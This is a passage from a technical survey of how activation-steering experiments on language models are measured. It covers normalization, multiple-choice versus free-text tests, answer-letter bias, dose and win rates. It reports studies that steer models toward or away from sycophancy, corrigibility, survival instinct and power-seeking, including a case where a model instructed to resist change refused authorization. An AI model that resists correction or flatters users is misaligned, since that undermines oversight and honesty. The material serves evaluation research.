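| Score (nats) | "Absolutely, congratulations!" | "No, I do not think it is." | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|
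| Sum | −6.0 | −10.8 | First |
| Average per token | −1.50 | −1.20 | Second |
| Average per byte | −0.21 | −0.43 | First |
| Sum minus the sum without the question (−8.0 and −15.8) | +2.0 | +5.0 | Second |

Measurements of interventions have the same problem. If steering adds 0.80 nats to the log-probability of the flattering reply and 1.35 to that of the honest one, the honest reply gains more in total. But the flattering reply gains more per token (0.20 nats versus 0.15), so a study using per-token averages would conclude that steering favored flattery. Comparing replies of equal length avoids this conflict between totals and per-token averages.

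Normalization can influence which intervention a study reports. Raj accepted a steering strength only if accuracy on each of three capability tests fell by no more than a set amount. One of them, HellaSwag, often determined the maximum strength. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a described event, and Raj compared the continuations by average log-probability per token. Comparing them by total log-probability instead could have changed which strengths Raj accepted.

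### A challenge to multiple-choice tests

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic challenge to multiple-choice tests of steering. They argued that an evaluation should test open-ended generation, account for the model's confidence in its tokens, allow comparisons between behaviors and include an informative baseline. They thought that most existing measures included such a baseline, but that the popular ones fell short on at least one of the other three requirements.

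They base their case for open-ended testing on an example about corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it. They instructed Llama 2 7B Chat never to let users change it, and added a CAA vector for corrigibility with a multiplier of 2. When they asked the model to authorize a more formal tone and listed two options, it chose "Yes, I authorize this change." When they made the same request without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization. The example has only one sampled reply per format, so it shows that the formats can disagree but not how often they do.

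A second example shows why one reply is a poor measure of an effect. The researchers steered the model toward myopia and had it complete a sentence about waiting a year for a better car, which began "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". Steering greatly changed the next-token probabilities, even though the printed completion favored waiting. "Latter" and "immediate" each had 39 percent, and the words for the quicker option ("immediate", "shorter", "short" and a few rarer ones) totaled about 56 percent. None of the baseline model's ten most likely words referred to that option. Sampling twenty replies would also have revealed the change, so the example is a stronger argument against judging single replies than against judging generated text.

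To measure such changes, Pres and colleagues took 50 open-ended prompts for each behavior from the original CAA study and had GPT-4 write two replies to each, one matching the behavior and one opposing it. They recorded Llama's log-likelihood for each reply with and without steering, and rescaled the values. They then averaged the shifts over the matching replies that were least likely under the baseline model and the opposing replies that were most likely, where the model had the most room to improve. For CAA, they used the original study's layer-13 vectors with a multiplier of 2. They also tested Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which shifts the activations of selected attention heads along a direction associated with truthfulness.

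In the table, a positive number always means a shift in the intended direction: matching replies became more likely or opposing replies less likely.

| Intervention | Matching, top 25% | Opposing, top 25% | Matching, top 75% | Opposing, top 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI for truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| CAA against hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| CAA for corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.003 |
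| CAA for myopia | −0.02 | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| CAA for hallucination | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| CAA for sycophancy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

ITI worked in both respects. The corrigibility vector made opposing replies less likely, but it also made corrigible replies slightly less likely. This is a small success of 0.03 when measured as the difference between the two kinds of reply, much as a logit difference compares two answers, but a small failure when measured by how likely the model is to give a corrigible reply. Reporting the two shifts separately reveals cases like this, where steering moves probability toward text in neither group.

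For the last row, Pres and colleagues tested the sycophancy vector on truthful and hallucinated statements, because the original CAA study had suggested that the vector might reduce truthfulness. The near-zero figures mean that it had almost no effect on truthfulness. They aren't evidence that CAA fails to change sycophancy.

The method only partly meets its first requirement. Llama never writes the replies that count toward the score, and GPT-4's wording may be unlike anything Llama would produce, a limitation Pres and colleagues acknowledge. The top quarter of 50 replies is only about a dozen, and the table has no error bars, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are weak evidence.

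### Is the rescaled unit comparable across behaviors?

Pres and colleagues rescaled the likelihoods to try to meet the third requirement, comparability between behaviors. For each behavior, they averaged the highest likelihood among the opposing replies and the lowest among the matching replies, then normalized all the values by that average. They did this separately for the baseline and the steered model.

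If the normalization divides each shift by the difference between a behavior's extremes, equal shifts can get different scores. For example, if the extremes for one behavior are −1 and −3 nats per token, they differ by 2, and a rise of 0.16 nats per token becomes 0.08. If the extremes for another behavior are −0.5 and −1.5, they differ by 1, and the same rise stays at 0.16.

Normalizing the two models separately can also make unchanged replies appear to shift. Suppose steering changes only the log-likelihood of the least likely matching reply, from −3 to −2.6. The divisor shrinks from 2 to 1.8, so a reply that stayed at −2 moves from −1.00 to −1.11 on the rescaled measure. This apparent fall of 0.11 is larger than any shift in the table. Conversely, if steering made every log-likelihood 10 percent more negative, the rescaled values wouldn't change.

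The unit is therefore comparable across behaviors only if their datasets have similar extremes and steering barely moves those extremes. The paper doesn't report the divisors, so readers can't check this or convert the 0.08 for ITI into nats. The table is good evidence that CAA's effects on written replies varied in direction, but weak evidence that one behavior was twice as steerable as another. Publishing the raw shifts per token beside the rescaled ones would solve most of the problem.

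### The same vector in both formats

Later studies applied steering vectors to both multiple-choice questions and free text. Raj chose the layer and strength of each vector using multiple-choice questions, then kept them fixed. On new multiple-choice questions, the vectors shifted the two-answer probability in the intended direction by 12 percentage points on average. Raj then tested three behaviors in free text with 24 prompts each, and a judge blinded to condition rated the replies from 0 to 4.

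The effect of sycophancy steering carried over well to free text. The average score was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 at baseline and 2.77 with positive steering. For refusal, the scores were 2.25, 2.62 and 2.51, so the vector could weaken refusal but not strengthen it. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08. Yet the same hallucination vectors moved answers in the intended direction in 7 of 8 conditions on TruthfulQA, a different question set that Raj also presented with two options. This suggests that the format, and not only the subject matter, caused the failure on free text.

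The disagreement is sharper in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, which extracted a CAA vector for sycophancy from each of three chat models and tested it on 300 new A/B questions and 20 open-ended prompts. In the open-ended prompts, users sought approval for dubious opinions, weak work, false facts or bad plans. Steering strength is in standard deviations of the activations along the vector, and the judge's scale runs from 0 to 100.

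| Model | Strength | Change in log-odds of the sycophantic answer (A/B) | Change in judge's sycophancy score (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | −3 | −1.33 | −6.2 (4.2) |
| SmolLM3 3B | +3 | −1.00 | +26.5 (6.7) |
| OLMo 3 7B | −3 | −0.76 | −11.0 (3.2) |
| OLMo 3 7B | +3 | −0.60 | +0.8 (3.4) |
| Tülu 3 8B | −3 | −0.93 | −5.2 (3.3) |
| Tülu 3 8B | +3 | −0.16 | +20.2 (6.7) |

Steering away from sycophancy lowered both measures in every model, though the drop in the judge's score was clear only for OLMo. Steering toward sycophancy also lowered the A/B measure in every model, but it greatly raised the judge's score for SmolLM3 and Tülu. The A/B results alone would suggest that the vector reduces sycophancy in both directions. The size of the vector does not explain the free-text effect on SmolLM3, since three random vectors of the same size raised the judge's score by only 4 points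 on average.

### Preferences for a letter or a word

The answer options were the main cause. In 200 of the 300 questions, option A was "Agree" and option B "Disagree". In SmolLM3, positive steering raised the log-probability of A relative to B by an average of 3.53 nats, whether or not A matched the user's opinion.

A simplified calculation shows how such a push lowers the score. SmolLM3's average probability of the sycophantic answer was 83 percent before steering. Suppose every question started at 83 percent, and a push toward A added 3.53 to the log-odds of the sycophantic answer when it was A and subtracted 3.53 when it was B. The probabilities would become 99.4 and 12.5 percent, so the average would fall to 56 percent even though the model's sensitivity to the user's opinion hadn't changed. A push toward B would have the same effect, which helps explain why steering in either direction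 lowered the score.

When the researchers swapped the two options, the push toward A became a push of 1.41 nats toward B, so much of the original push came from the option's content rather than its letter. If the effects of content and letter simply add, the content, mainly the word "Agree", contributed about 2.5 nats and the letter A contributed 1.1.

This explanation is incomplete. The log-odds difference between the sycophantic answer and the other answer has no ceiling, and the questions were balanced between the letters, so the push toward A should have canceled out in the average. That average still fell by 1.90 nats. Steering may also have made the answer depend less on what the user had said. When the researchers steered only the start of the model's reply, not the prompt, the push toward A nearly disappeared, and the A/B measure moved in the expected direction by only 0.06.

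A preference for option A can also make steering look stronger than it is. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of synthetic training data, compares standard accuracy with robust accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model gives the target answer in both orders of the options. The model's preference for A inflated standard accuracy, and robust accuracy rose more slowly as steering strength increased. The paper therefore uses robust accuracy for its main results, reporting the value at a steering multiplier of 1 minus the value at −1.

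Standard accuracy, averaged over both answer orders, equals robust accuracy (the share of questions the model gets right in both orders) plus half the share it gets right in only one. If robust accuracy rises more slowly than standard accuracy, the share right in only one order is growing, so part of the gain in standard accuracy comes from answer position. A model that always answers A scores 50 percent on the standard measure and 0 on the robust one. Random guessing scores 50 and 25 percent, so the two measures need different chance baselines.

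Showing the answer options in both orders, as Kelkar and colleagues did with Gemma, removes a constant letter preference from the average logit difference. If the preference adds b to the difference in one order, it subtracts b in the other. Showing both orders doesn't remove the preference's effect on the sycophancy rate. In a balanced set, a model that answers A 90 percent of the time will have a measured sycophancy rate between 40 and 60 percent, however strongly the user's opinion influences it. An effect that is measurable in the logit difference can therefore barely change the rate.

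Models without chat training provide an extreme example. *Don't Blame The Preferences* also tests models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Asked for a one-label verdict, the base version of OLMo sided with the poster in 99.7 percent of cases and the base version of SmolLM3 in 0.2 percent, so each model gave almost every post the same label. When the models replied to the same posts in free text, a judge found emotional validation of the poster in 5.1 percent of OLMo's replies and 6.8 percent of SmolLM3's. Many of those replies were incoherent, and validating the poster isn't the same as taking their side, but the gap in verdicts clearly did not reflect a similar gap in sycophancy.

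Tests based on the first token can also miss much of what a model might write. Before steering, the three chat models in the same study assigned the two answer letters a combined probability of only 33 to 60 percent. The rest went to other tokens, any of which could begin a written answer of either kind.

Steering can also change the written reply without changing the chosen letter, the reverse of what happened in the corrigibility example. When a user posing as the philosopher John Locke defended empiricism, unsteered Gemma praised Locke and agreed with the argument. With the Skeptic vector, it wrote "I must respectfully disagree", but Kelkar and colleagues recorded no change in its A/B answer to that item.

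### Choosing methods and layers

Researchers often use multiple-choice results to choose a steering method or layer, but the best choice may differ in free text. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compares CAA with three alternatives on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, following the original CAA study's procedure for open-ended questions. The table gives CAA's effect in each format as the gap between positive and negative steering.

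| Behavior | Gap in answer probability (percentage points) | Gap in judge's score (1–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 64.3 | 0.40 |
| Corrigibility | 61.4 | 2.28 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 55.0 | 0.22 |
| Self-awareness | 50.4 | 0.76 |
| Survival instinct | 39.6 | 0.89 |
| Wealth seeking | 35.6 | 0.44 |
| Taking one box in Newcomb's problem | 33.2 | 2.66 |

Refusal had the largest effect in multiple choice and one of the smallest in free text. One-boxing, a choice in a well-known decision theory puzzle, had the smallest effect in multiple choice and the largest in free text. The rank correlation between the columns is −0.46, although with seven behaviors this could easily arise by chance. The intervention also differed between the columns. The researchers tuned the multiplier for the multiple-choice tests, but for the free-text tests they used multipliers of 1 and −1 and separate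 vectors built from written-out answers.

The ranking of methods also changed. In multiple choice, CAA beat all three alternatives on every behavior. In free text, a method that takes its direction from a trained classifier beat CAA on corrigibility, survival instinct and wealth seeking. For corrigibility, the classifier method's gap was 7.58 points on the judge's scale, compared with 2.28 for CAA. Averaging the free-text results over all seven behaviors would rank the classifier method above CAA, even though CAA won on four.

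Researchers often build separate vectors for free text because a written reply has no single answer token to take activations from. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) considers three options: the position just before the reply starts, the last token of the reply, and an average over all its tokens. The position before the reply can capture only what the model is about to do, while the last token comes after the model has processed the whole reply. Two papers that report "CAA in free text" may therefore have used quite different vectors.

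Even with the same vector and data, steering at two different layers can have similar effects on answer tokens but very different effects on whole responses. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, steering Tülu raised the log-odds of the sycophantic answer by at most 0.19 at layer 15 and 0.20 at layer 27, so the A/B test gave almost no reason to prefer either layer for making the model more sycophantic. In free text, the largest rise in the judge's score was 27.0 points at layer 15 and 1.5 points at layer 27. A researcher who chose layer 27 for its slightly higher A/B result would therefore have barely increased sycophancy in the model's written responses.

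Agreement can also be weaker for individual prompts than for averages. Braun built steering vectors from the same datasets using different prompt formats. Datasets that were easy to steer with one format were usually easy to steer with the others, with correlations often above 0.8. The responses of individual prompts were much less consistent across formats, and some of those correlations were negative. Tan and colleagues' steerability slopes, which use answer tokens only, may therefore be informative about a behavior in general without predicting how steering will affect a particular conversation.

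### Limits of free-text tests

Free text is closer to how people use models, but a free-text test, like a poorly balanced multiple-choice test, can fail to distinguish sycophancy from a general tendency to agree. All 20 open-ended prompts in *Don't Blame The Preferences* asked for agreement, so a vector that made the model agree with everything would have raised the sycophancy score just as well.

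*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) measures agreement with both sides of each topic. Steering against sycophancy cut agreement with the two opposing stances on evenly balanced opinions by 92 and 75 percent of their baseline levels. It also cut agreement with correct statements of hard fact by 20 percent. The steering vector had made the model more disagreeable in general. A test that used only false statements would have missed this, because agreement with them was already close to zero.

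Steering can also damage generated text in ways that answer tokens cannot show. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered the summaries of thirteen models. They could control topic, sentiment and reading difficulty, but toxicity appeared only at high steering strengths that badly degraded the text. As they raised the strength, models first invented facts that fitted the target property and later repeated words associated with it.

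Such failures make the effect size harder to interpret. In the smallest Llama model, average sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1 rose from −0.08 without steering to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. The second increase was about twice as large as the first, but a sentiment score alone can't distinguish a cheerful summary from one that repeats cheerful words. Braun and colleagues therefore also measured repetition, perplexity and similarity to reference summaries.

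Raj excluded 12 of 288 matched sets of replies, all from Llama 3.1, because at least one reply in each had not ended after 4,096 tokens. Negative refusal steering caused seven of these failures, out of 24 prompts, and positive hallucination steering caused the other five. The judge's scores for those conditions therefore cover only the prompts on which the steered model finished its reply.

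## How is the strength of an intervention measured?

The strength of an intervention can mean the dose, which is how much of it researchers apply, or the response, which is how much the model's behavior changes. Logit differences, probabilities and judge scores all measure the response. Without knowing the dose, a reader can't tell whether a large response came from an effective steering vector or from adding a lot of it. Steering papers usually report only the multiplier, which is not enough to specify the dose.

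### What sets the dose

Five things determine the dose in a steering experiment:

- The multiplier scales the vector.
- The vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The length times the multiplier gives the distance that steering moves an activation.
- The layer matters because all later layers process whatever steering adds. Braun notes that CAA vectors lose much of their power far from the layer they came from, and *Belief Dynamics* reports that steering typically works at only one layer or a few.
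- The token positions determine how many activations change. In a 100-token prompt, steering every position changes 100 activations at that layer, while steering the last position changes one.
- The size of the model's own activations determines whether a given distance is large or small for that model.

Suppose activations at some layer have a typical length of 100, and researchers have two vectors for the same behavior, P with length 5 and Q with length 50. The responses in the table are invented.

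| Vector | Multiplier | Distance moved | Distance relative to a typical activation | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 5 | 5% | +0.5 |
| Q | 1 | 50 | 50% | +2.0 |
| P | 10 | 50 | 50% | +5.0 |

At a multiplier of 1, vector Q has four times the effect of vector P but moves the activation ten times as far. When both move the activation the same distance, P has 2.5 times the effect of Q. If a paper reported only the multiplier and the response, readers who wanted the most effect from the smallest disturbance would wrongly choose Q.

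Tan and colleagues defend the plain multiplier for CAA. At a multiplier of 1, a CAA vector moves an activation by the average gap between matching and non-matching answers. They argue that this gives a multiplier of 1 the same meaning across layers and concepts, whereas methods that return vectors of length 1 need extra tuning. The argument is reasonable if the dose is meant to be one typical gap, but the distances are still unequal, because the gap may be much wider for one behavior than for another.

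The same researchers did equalize lengths in one part of their study. They built several vectors for each behavior, using prompts with different added instructions, and rescaled them all to the length of the vector from the plain prompt. They warn that otherwise one vector could appear to steer better merely because it was longer.

### Steerability as a slope

The unit of steerability, Tan and colleagues' slope over seven evenly spaced multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, is logits per unit of multiplier. If y(λ) is the mean logit difference at multiplier λ, the least-squares formula simplifies to:

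S = { 1.5·[y(1.5) − y(−1.5)] + [y(1) − y(−1)] + 0.5·[y(0.5) − y(−0.5)] } / 7

The 7 is the sum of the squared multipliers. The baseline, y(0), does not affect the slope, which depends only on the differences between positive and negative steering. One vector might raise the logit difference by 1 for each unit of multiplier in both directions. Another might lower it by 2 per unit when the multiplier is negative and have no effect when it is positive. Both have a steerability of exactly 1.0, but only the first can strengthen the behavior. A plot of the seven means would show this difference.

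Readers also can't compare slopes across vectors unless the paper publishes the vectors' lengths. In the invented example, assuming straight-line responses, P has a slope of 0.5 and Q has a slope of 2.0. Dividing by the lengths gives 0.10 logits per unit of distance for P and 0.04 for Q.

Tan and colleagues avoid some of these problems with a ratio they call relative steerability. To test whether a vector built from one kind of prompt works on another, they divide its slope on the new prompts by the slope of a native vector, one built from those prompts. The units cancel, so a value of 0.8 means that the transferred vector has 80 percent of the native vector's slope. They excluded cases where the native slope was below 0.25, because a small denominator makes the ratio unstable and they considered any ratio there likely to be just noise.

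How well a straight line fits depends on the unit and the range of multipliers. In *Belief Dynamics*, the log-odds of an answer on Llama 3.1 8B changed roughly linearly with the multiplier, while the probability followed an S-shaped curve, rising almost linearly between −1 and 1 and then tapering off. This pattern held from −3 to 3 for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, but only from −1.5 to 1.5 for two datasets on moral nihilism, and it broke down at very large multipliers. A slope measured in percentage points therefore shrinks as researchers widen the range, even when the slope in log-odds stays the same.

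Tan and colleagues recalculated steerability over several ranges and found that the overall trends stayed highly consistent. This supports their ranking of datasets more than it supports any particular slope, because changing the range can alter every slope without changing the ranking.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues calculated these slopes for 40 datasets on two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They also fitted a slope to each input separately, which earlier studies had not done. The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets nearly half were negative.

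The mean effect of a steering vector does not show how the effect varies across prompts. A mean of +0.5 logits could come from a shift of +0.5 on every prompt, or from +1.0 on two thirds of the prompts and −0.5 on the rest. In the second case, a user who relied on the vector would get the opposite of the intended effect on one prompt in three.

This is partly because a vector can push toward a particular answer word, as the sycophancy vectors did with "Agree". Suppose that on every question, steering shifts the logit difference by 1.0 toward the behavior and by 1.5 toward "Yes". The logit difference then rises by 2.5 when "Yes" is the answer that matches the behavior and falls by 0.5 when "No" is. Over a balanced dataset, the average is an increase of 1.0, even though steering shifts half of the prompts away from the behavior.

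Tan and colleagues found patterns of this kind and called them steerability bias. Most datasets with yes-or-no answers were easier to steer toward "Yes", while the easier letter in A-or-B datasets varied by dataset. The bias appeared even though they had balanced the answers in the training data. Correcting for the model's baseline preference for a letter wouldn't remove it either, because the bias is in how much steering changes that preference. In some datasets the bias explained much of the variation between inputs, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained.

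Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured the change in each prompt's logit difference at a multiplier of 1, which is simpler than the slope. They also reported the share of prompts with a negative change, which is opposite to the intended direction. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets, with 250 training examples and 500 test prompts per dataset. The change was negative for about a third of all prompts, ranging from 3 percent in the most reliable dataset to 50 percent in the least reliable.

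The two definitions of a wrong-way input can disagree. Tan and colleagues use the slope over seven multipliers, while Braun and colleagues use a single comparison with the baseline. If negative steering weakens a behavior strongly and positive steering weakens it slightly, the slope is positive but the change at a multiplier of 1 is negative. The single comparison is better for someone who plans to use the vector in one direction at one multiplier, because it measures the effect of that use.

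The share of wrong-way prompts is also safer than a slope for comparing vectors of unknown length. If each prompt's response is linear in the dose, doubling the dose doubles every change but reverses none, so the share stays the same. However, a change of −0.01 counts as much as a change of −3, so the share needs to be reported with an effect size.

### Does a weak effect mean a weak dose?

Braun and colleagues also looked for properties of the training data that predict whether a steering vector will work. One was directional agreement between the vector and the activation differences for individual examples. They measured it with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. When agreement was high, the steering vector had larger effects and moved fewer prompts the wrong way.

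Datasets whose individual differences agree more may show larger effects partly because they produce a larger dose. Suppose all the individual differences have a length of 10. If they all point the same way, their average also has a length of 10. If each has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the average, the average has a length of 5, because the parts that disagree cancel. At a fixed multiplier of 1, the second dataset gets half the dose, so it would show a smaller effect even if the model were equally sensitive to both vectors.

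A smaller dose can't easily explain the wrong-way prompts, however, because shortening the vector doesn't reverse the sign of a linear response. The finding that agreement also predicts fewer wrong-way prompts is therefore the stronger evidence that scattered differences produce a worse vector. The researchers found the same two links with another predictor, how far activations for matching and non-matching answers separate along the steering direction.

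Vector length may also affect comparisons between models. Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the steerability of datasets on Llama and on Qwen, and concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. That may well be right, but a dataset that produces short steering vectors in both models would also rank low in both. Repeating the analysis with slopes per unit of distance would show how much of the correlation depends on vector length.

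Steering vectors of the same length can differ in direction and effect. Braun and colleagues built vectors for the same behavior from seven types of prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. All seven types raised the logit difference on average, and none was clearly better than the others. Yet vectors from the same training examples had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, so some were almost at right angles. Vectors with different directions can therefore have similar average effects.

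### Steering at the size of natural changes

An intervention's strength can be measured by comparing the change it makes to an activation with the change that occurs when the model reads a different prompt. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, used this comparison to test function vectors, which are made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task.

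For translation, a correct prompt contained pairs such as "dog" and "perro", followed by a new word to translate. A shuffled prompt had the same words but reassigned the answers, so the examples no longer demonstrated translation. The researchers measured the natural change as the distance between the model's activations on the two prompts, at one layer and at the last token. They then steered the model on the shuffled prompt, once with the vector at its usual size and once with it shrunk to the size of the natural change.

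The response was the gain in the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative. Dividing it by a reference gain put the two models on one scale. The reference gain came from copying the correct prompt's last-token activations into the chosen layer and every later one. Each experiment used 64 new prompts.

| | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
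| Median natural change (length) | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| Steering vector at usual size (length) | 210.80 | 20.22 |
| Usual size divided by natural change | 77 | 26 |
| Reference gain (nats) | 4.41 | 2.64 |
| Response at usual size (share of reference) | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Response at natural size (share of reference) | 0.007 | 0.017 |

At its usual size, the vector gained about 2.4 nats in Qwen and 2.2 in Llama. At the natural size, it gained only 0.03 and 0.04 nats. Copying the correct prompt's activation into that single layer also had almost no effect. Shih and colleagues conclude that steering can succeed without recreating the state the model reaches when it performs the task normally.

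The smaller dose can largely explain the near-zero responses, without a threshold above which the vector suddenly starts to work. If the response were proportional to the dose, shrinking the vector by a factor of 77 in Qwen would cut the response from 0.544 to 0.007, which is what happened. In Llama, proportional shrinking would give 0.032, about twice the observed 0.017. Both predictions are rough because the natural change differs from prompt to prompt, but they suggest that the large vector worked mainly because of its size.

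The comparison between the two models also depends on the unit used to measure intervention strength. The response in nats was about nine times as large in Llama as in Qwen per unit of distance, but less than three times as large per natural change. Much of the apparent difference in sensitivity came from the different scales of the models' activations, and the rest could reflect the different tasks.

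Shih and colleagues then replaced the function vector with other directions of the same length. In Llama, four substitutes had responses between −0.316 and 0.085, far below the real vector's 0.824. In Qwen, three substitutes, including a function vector for a different task, had responses between 0.612 and 0.665, above the real vector's 0.544. Only a random direction did clearly worse, at 0.175. Without these controls, the effect on verb tense would have seemed specific to the Qwen vector.

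The study covers one task and one layer per model, both chosen because steering worked well there. Its numbers don't transfer directly to CAA, where a multiplier of 1 already equals an average difference between two sets of activations. That difference is measured at the answer letter's position, but researchers often add it at other positions. Reporting the ratio of the intervention's size to that of a natural change would let readers see whether a CAA experiment used an ordinary intervention or an extreme one.

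### Doses scaled by their effects

Another approach bases the scale on the range of steering strengths that have a consistent effect. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, steered eight models along a direction linked to approving or rejecting statements. For each model and layer, they found the widest range of multipliers over which average support for a set of value statements moved in only one direction as the multiplier increased, both in A/B answers and in ratings from 0 to 9. They then relabeled the ends of this range −1 and 1.

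Negative and positive coefficients were scaled separately. If the usable range of multipliers ran from −20 to 50, a coefficient of −0.5 would mean a multiplier of −10, and a coefficient of 0.5 would mean a multiplier of 25. Coefficients of equal size and opposite sign can therefore produce multipliers of different sizes, and they can also have unequal side effects. When one Qwen model argued for or against controversial claims, a judge rated 66.7 percent of its arguments as sound at a coefficient of −1 and 36.7 percent at a coefficient of 1.

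This scale makes it easy to plot eight models on one graph, but it defines the dose partly by the model's response. The maximum is 1 for every model, whether the model tolerates only a tiny push or a huge one. The method also guarantees that steering moves support for the value statements consistently within the range, so the scaling partly explains why all eight models show this effect. The effect on judging the sentiment of news headlines is better evidence because the researchers didn't use that task to set the range.

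*Don't Blame The Preferences* avoids this problem by expressing strength in standard deviations computed from the model's activations alone, before anyone measures the behavior.

Nonlinear methods make the problem harder because the same nominal strength can move different activations by different distances. Raval and colleagues apply their curved method in a transformed space and then map the result back to ordinary activations. The same step in the transformed space moved some activations much farther than others, whereas their linear baseline moves every activation by the same distance. A strength of 5 in one method therefore has no fixed equivalent in the other.

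The reported effects on answer choices are maximums. The curved method raised the probability of power-seeking answers in the small Llama model by up to 47 percentage points, compared with up to 16 for the linear method. This comparison shows how far each method can move the model. Testing whether the curved method has more effect for the same disturbance would require matching the two methods' average distances.

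### Is a shift of 0.2 logits effective?

Some papers turn the response into a yes-or-no result. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, Becker, Chu and Lao (2026) propose a method that chooses a multiplier for each prompt. They call steering effective on a prompt if the logit difference moves by at least 0.2 in the intended direction.

A shift of 0.2 in the logit difference multiplies the odds by 1.22. It raises a probability of 50 percent to 55 percent, 90 percent to 91.7 percent, and 1 percent to 1.2 percent. At a temperature of 0, it changes the model's answer only if the logit difference started between −0.2 and 0. If the differences in a dataset were spread evenly from −4 to 4, a shift of 0.2 on every prompt would count as 100 percent effective when measured by the share of prompts shifted, but it would change 2.5 percent of the answers.

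(These figures assume that the threshold applies to the logit difference between the two answers. The formula in the paper instead subtracts the steered run's logits from the original run's, which would not give the odds between two answers.)

Becker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how large a logit shift must be to change behavior meaningfully. They justify their threshold of 0.2 by observing that most interventions that move the logit difference in the intended direction also pass it. This observation shows that the threshold is easy to pass but not that passing it changes what the model does.

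Their threshold is also lenient given the size of the multipliers. The new method usually selected multipliers between 3 and 4, so a prompt with a slope of about 0.06 logits per unit of multiplier would pass. Tan and colleagues, who used the same collection of questions, considered slopes below 0.25 too small to divide by.

The dose also complicates comparisons between methods. For questions about general self-awareness, the effectiveness rate was 55.2 percent with the new method, 40.5 percent with a fixed multiplier and 8.6 percent with a simple grid. The fixed multiplier was 3.88, the average that the new method had selected, so those two doses are similar. But the new method samples five multipliers and evaluates each by its effect on the logit difference, which also determines the effectiveness rate. Some of its advantage may come from this selection.

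The grid used multipliers of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the researchers describe averaging the results over all five. If a vector's effect were exactly proportional to the multiplier, its gains at 1 and 2 would cancel its losses at −1 and −2, and the average effect would be zero. The rate of 8.6 percent is therefore poor evidence that ordinary steering fails.

Any effectiveness rate of this kind rises with the size of the intervention. Becker and colleagues report that a multiplier of 8 almost always shifted the logit difference but often made the text incoherent or off-topic. A more useful threshold would be based on a consequence, such as a given share of changed answers, and would require the text to remain readable. Researchers could also require the shift to exceed what random vectors of the same length produce.

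### Doses in prompting and fine-tuning

*Belief Dynamics* provides a way to put steering and prompting on one scale. Its authors placed up to 128 worked examples in the prompt, each answering a question as a particular persona would, and steered the model toward the same persona. They then fitted this equation:

log-odds = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α)

Here m is the multiplier, N is the number of examples and b is the log-odds without steering or examples. The constants a and γ measure how sensitive the model is to steering and to examples, respectively. The exponent allows each further example to add less than the one before. In the underlying theory, a equals the squared length of the concept's direction, but real steering vectors only approximate that direction, so the researchers estimated a from the data.

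Suppose b = −4, a = 1, γ = 0.5 and 1−α = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 64 examples before the persona's answer reaches 50 percent, because 0.5 × √64 = 4, which offsets b. With a steering multiplier of 1 it needs 36, and with a multiplier of 2 it needs 16. The first unit of steering therefore replaces 28 examples and the second replaces 20. The number of examples that a unit of steering replaces isn't constant, but it can be calculated from the equation at any point.

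Across five personas on Llama 3.1 8B, the equation's predictions for multipliers left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The equation also predicted the number of examples needed to reach 50 percent, with a correlation of 0.97. But the researchers fitted it to averages over prompts, which could conceal inputs that steering moves in the wrong direction, like those in the studies of CAA. Steering also had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

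Most prompts have no countable dose. Tan and colleagues, for example, added the sentence "You believe you are not being watched by humans." An instruction like this is either present or absent, and a longer or more emphatic version isn't a known multiple of it. Researchers can still compare responses to several instructions, but they can't calculate a dose-response slope.

Fine-tuning settings include the number of training examples, the number of passes through them and the learning rate. Like the multiplier, these settings describe what the researchers did, not how much the model changed. The size of the change in the model's weights is more like the length of a steering vector, although equally large changes to different weights can have very different effects.

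Kullback–Leibler divergence from the baseline can measure the strength of all three kinds of intervention, because it compares the models' output probabilities regardless of how the intervention was made. Researchers who train models by reinforcement learning often track it for this reason. Because it measures outputs, it is partly a measure of response, so a study that uses it as a dose should calculate it on ordinary prompts unrelated to the target behavior. Plotting the target behavior against this divergence would show how much each method changes that behavior for a given amount of change elsewhere.

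## What does a win rate say about the size of an effect?

A win rate measures how often one model's responses beat another's, but not how much better they are. A tiny improvement that a judge notices every time can produce a win rate near 100 percent, while a large improvement on a few prompts can produce one just above 50 percent. The win rate also depends on the opponent, how ties are counted, and how much the judge favors features such as length.

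Researchers calculate a win rate by giving two models the same prompts and asking a judge which response to each prompt is better. In an alignment experiment, the obvious model to compare against is the baseline, but public benchmarks usually compare every model with one fixed outside model.

### Counting wins and ties
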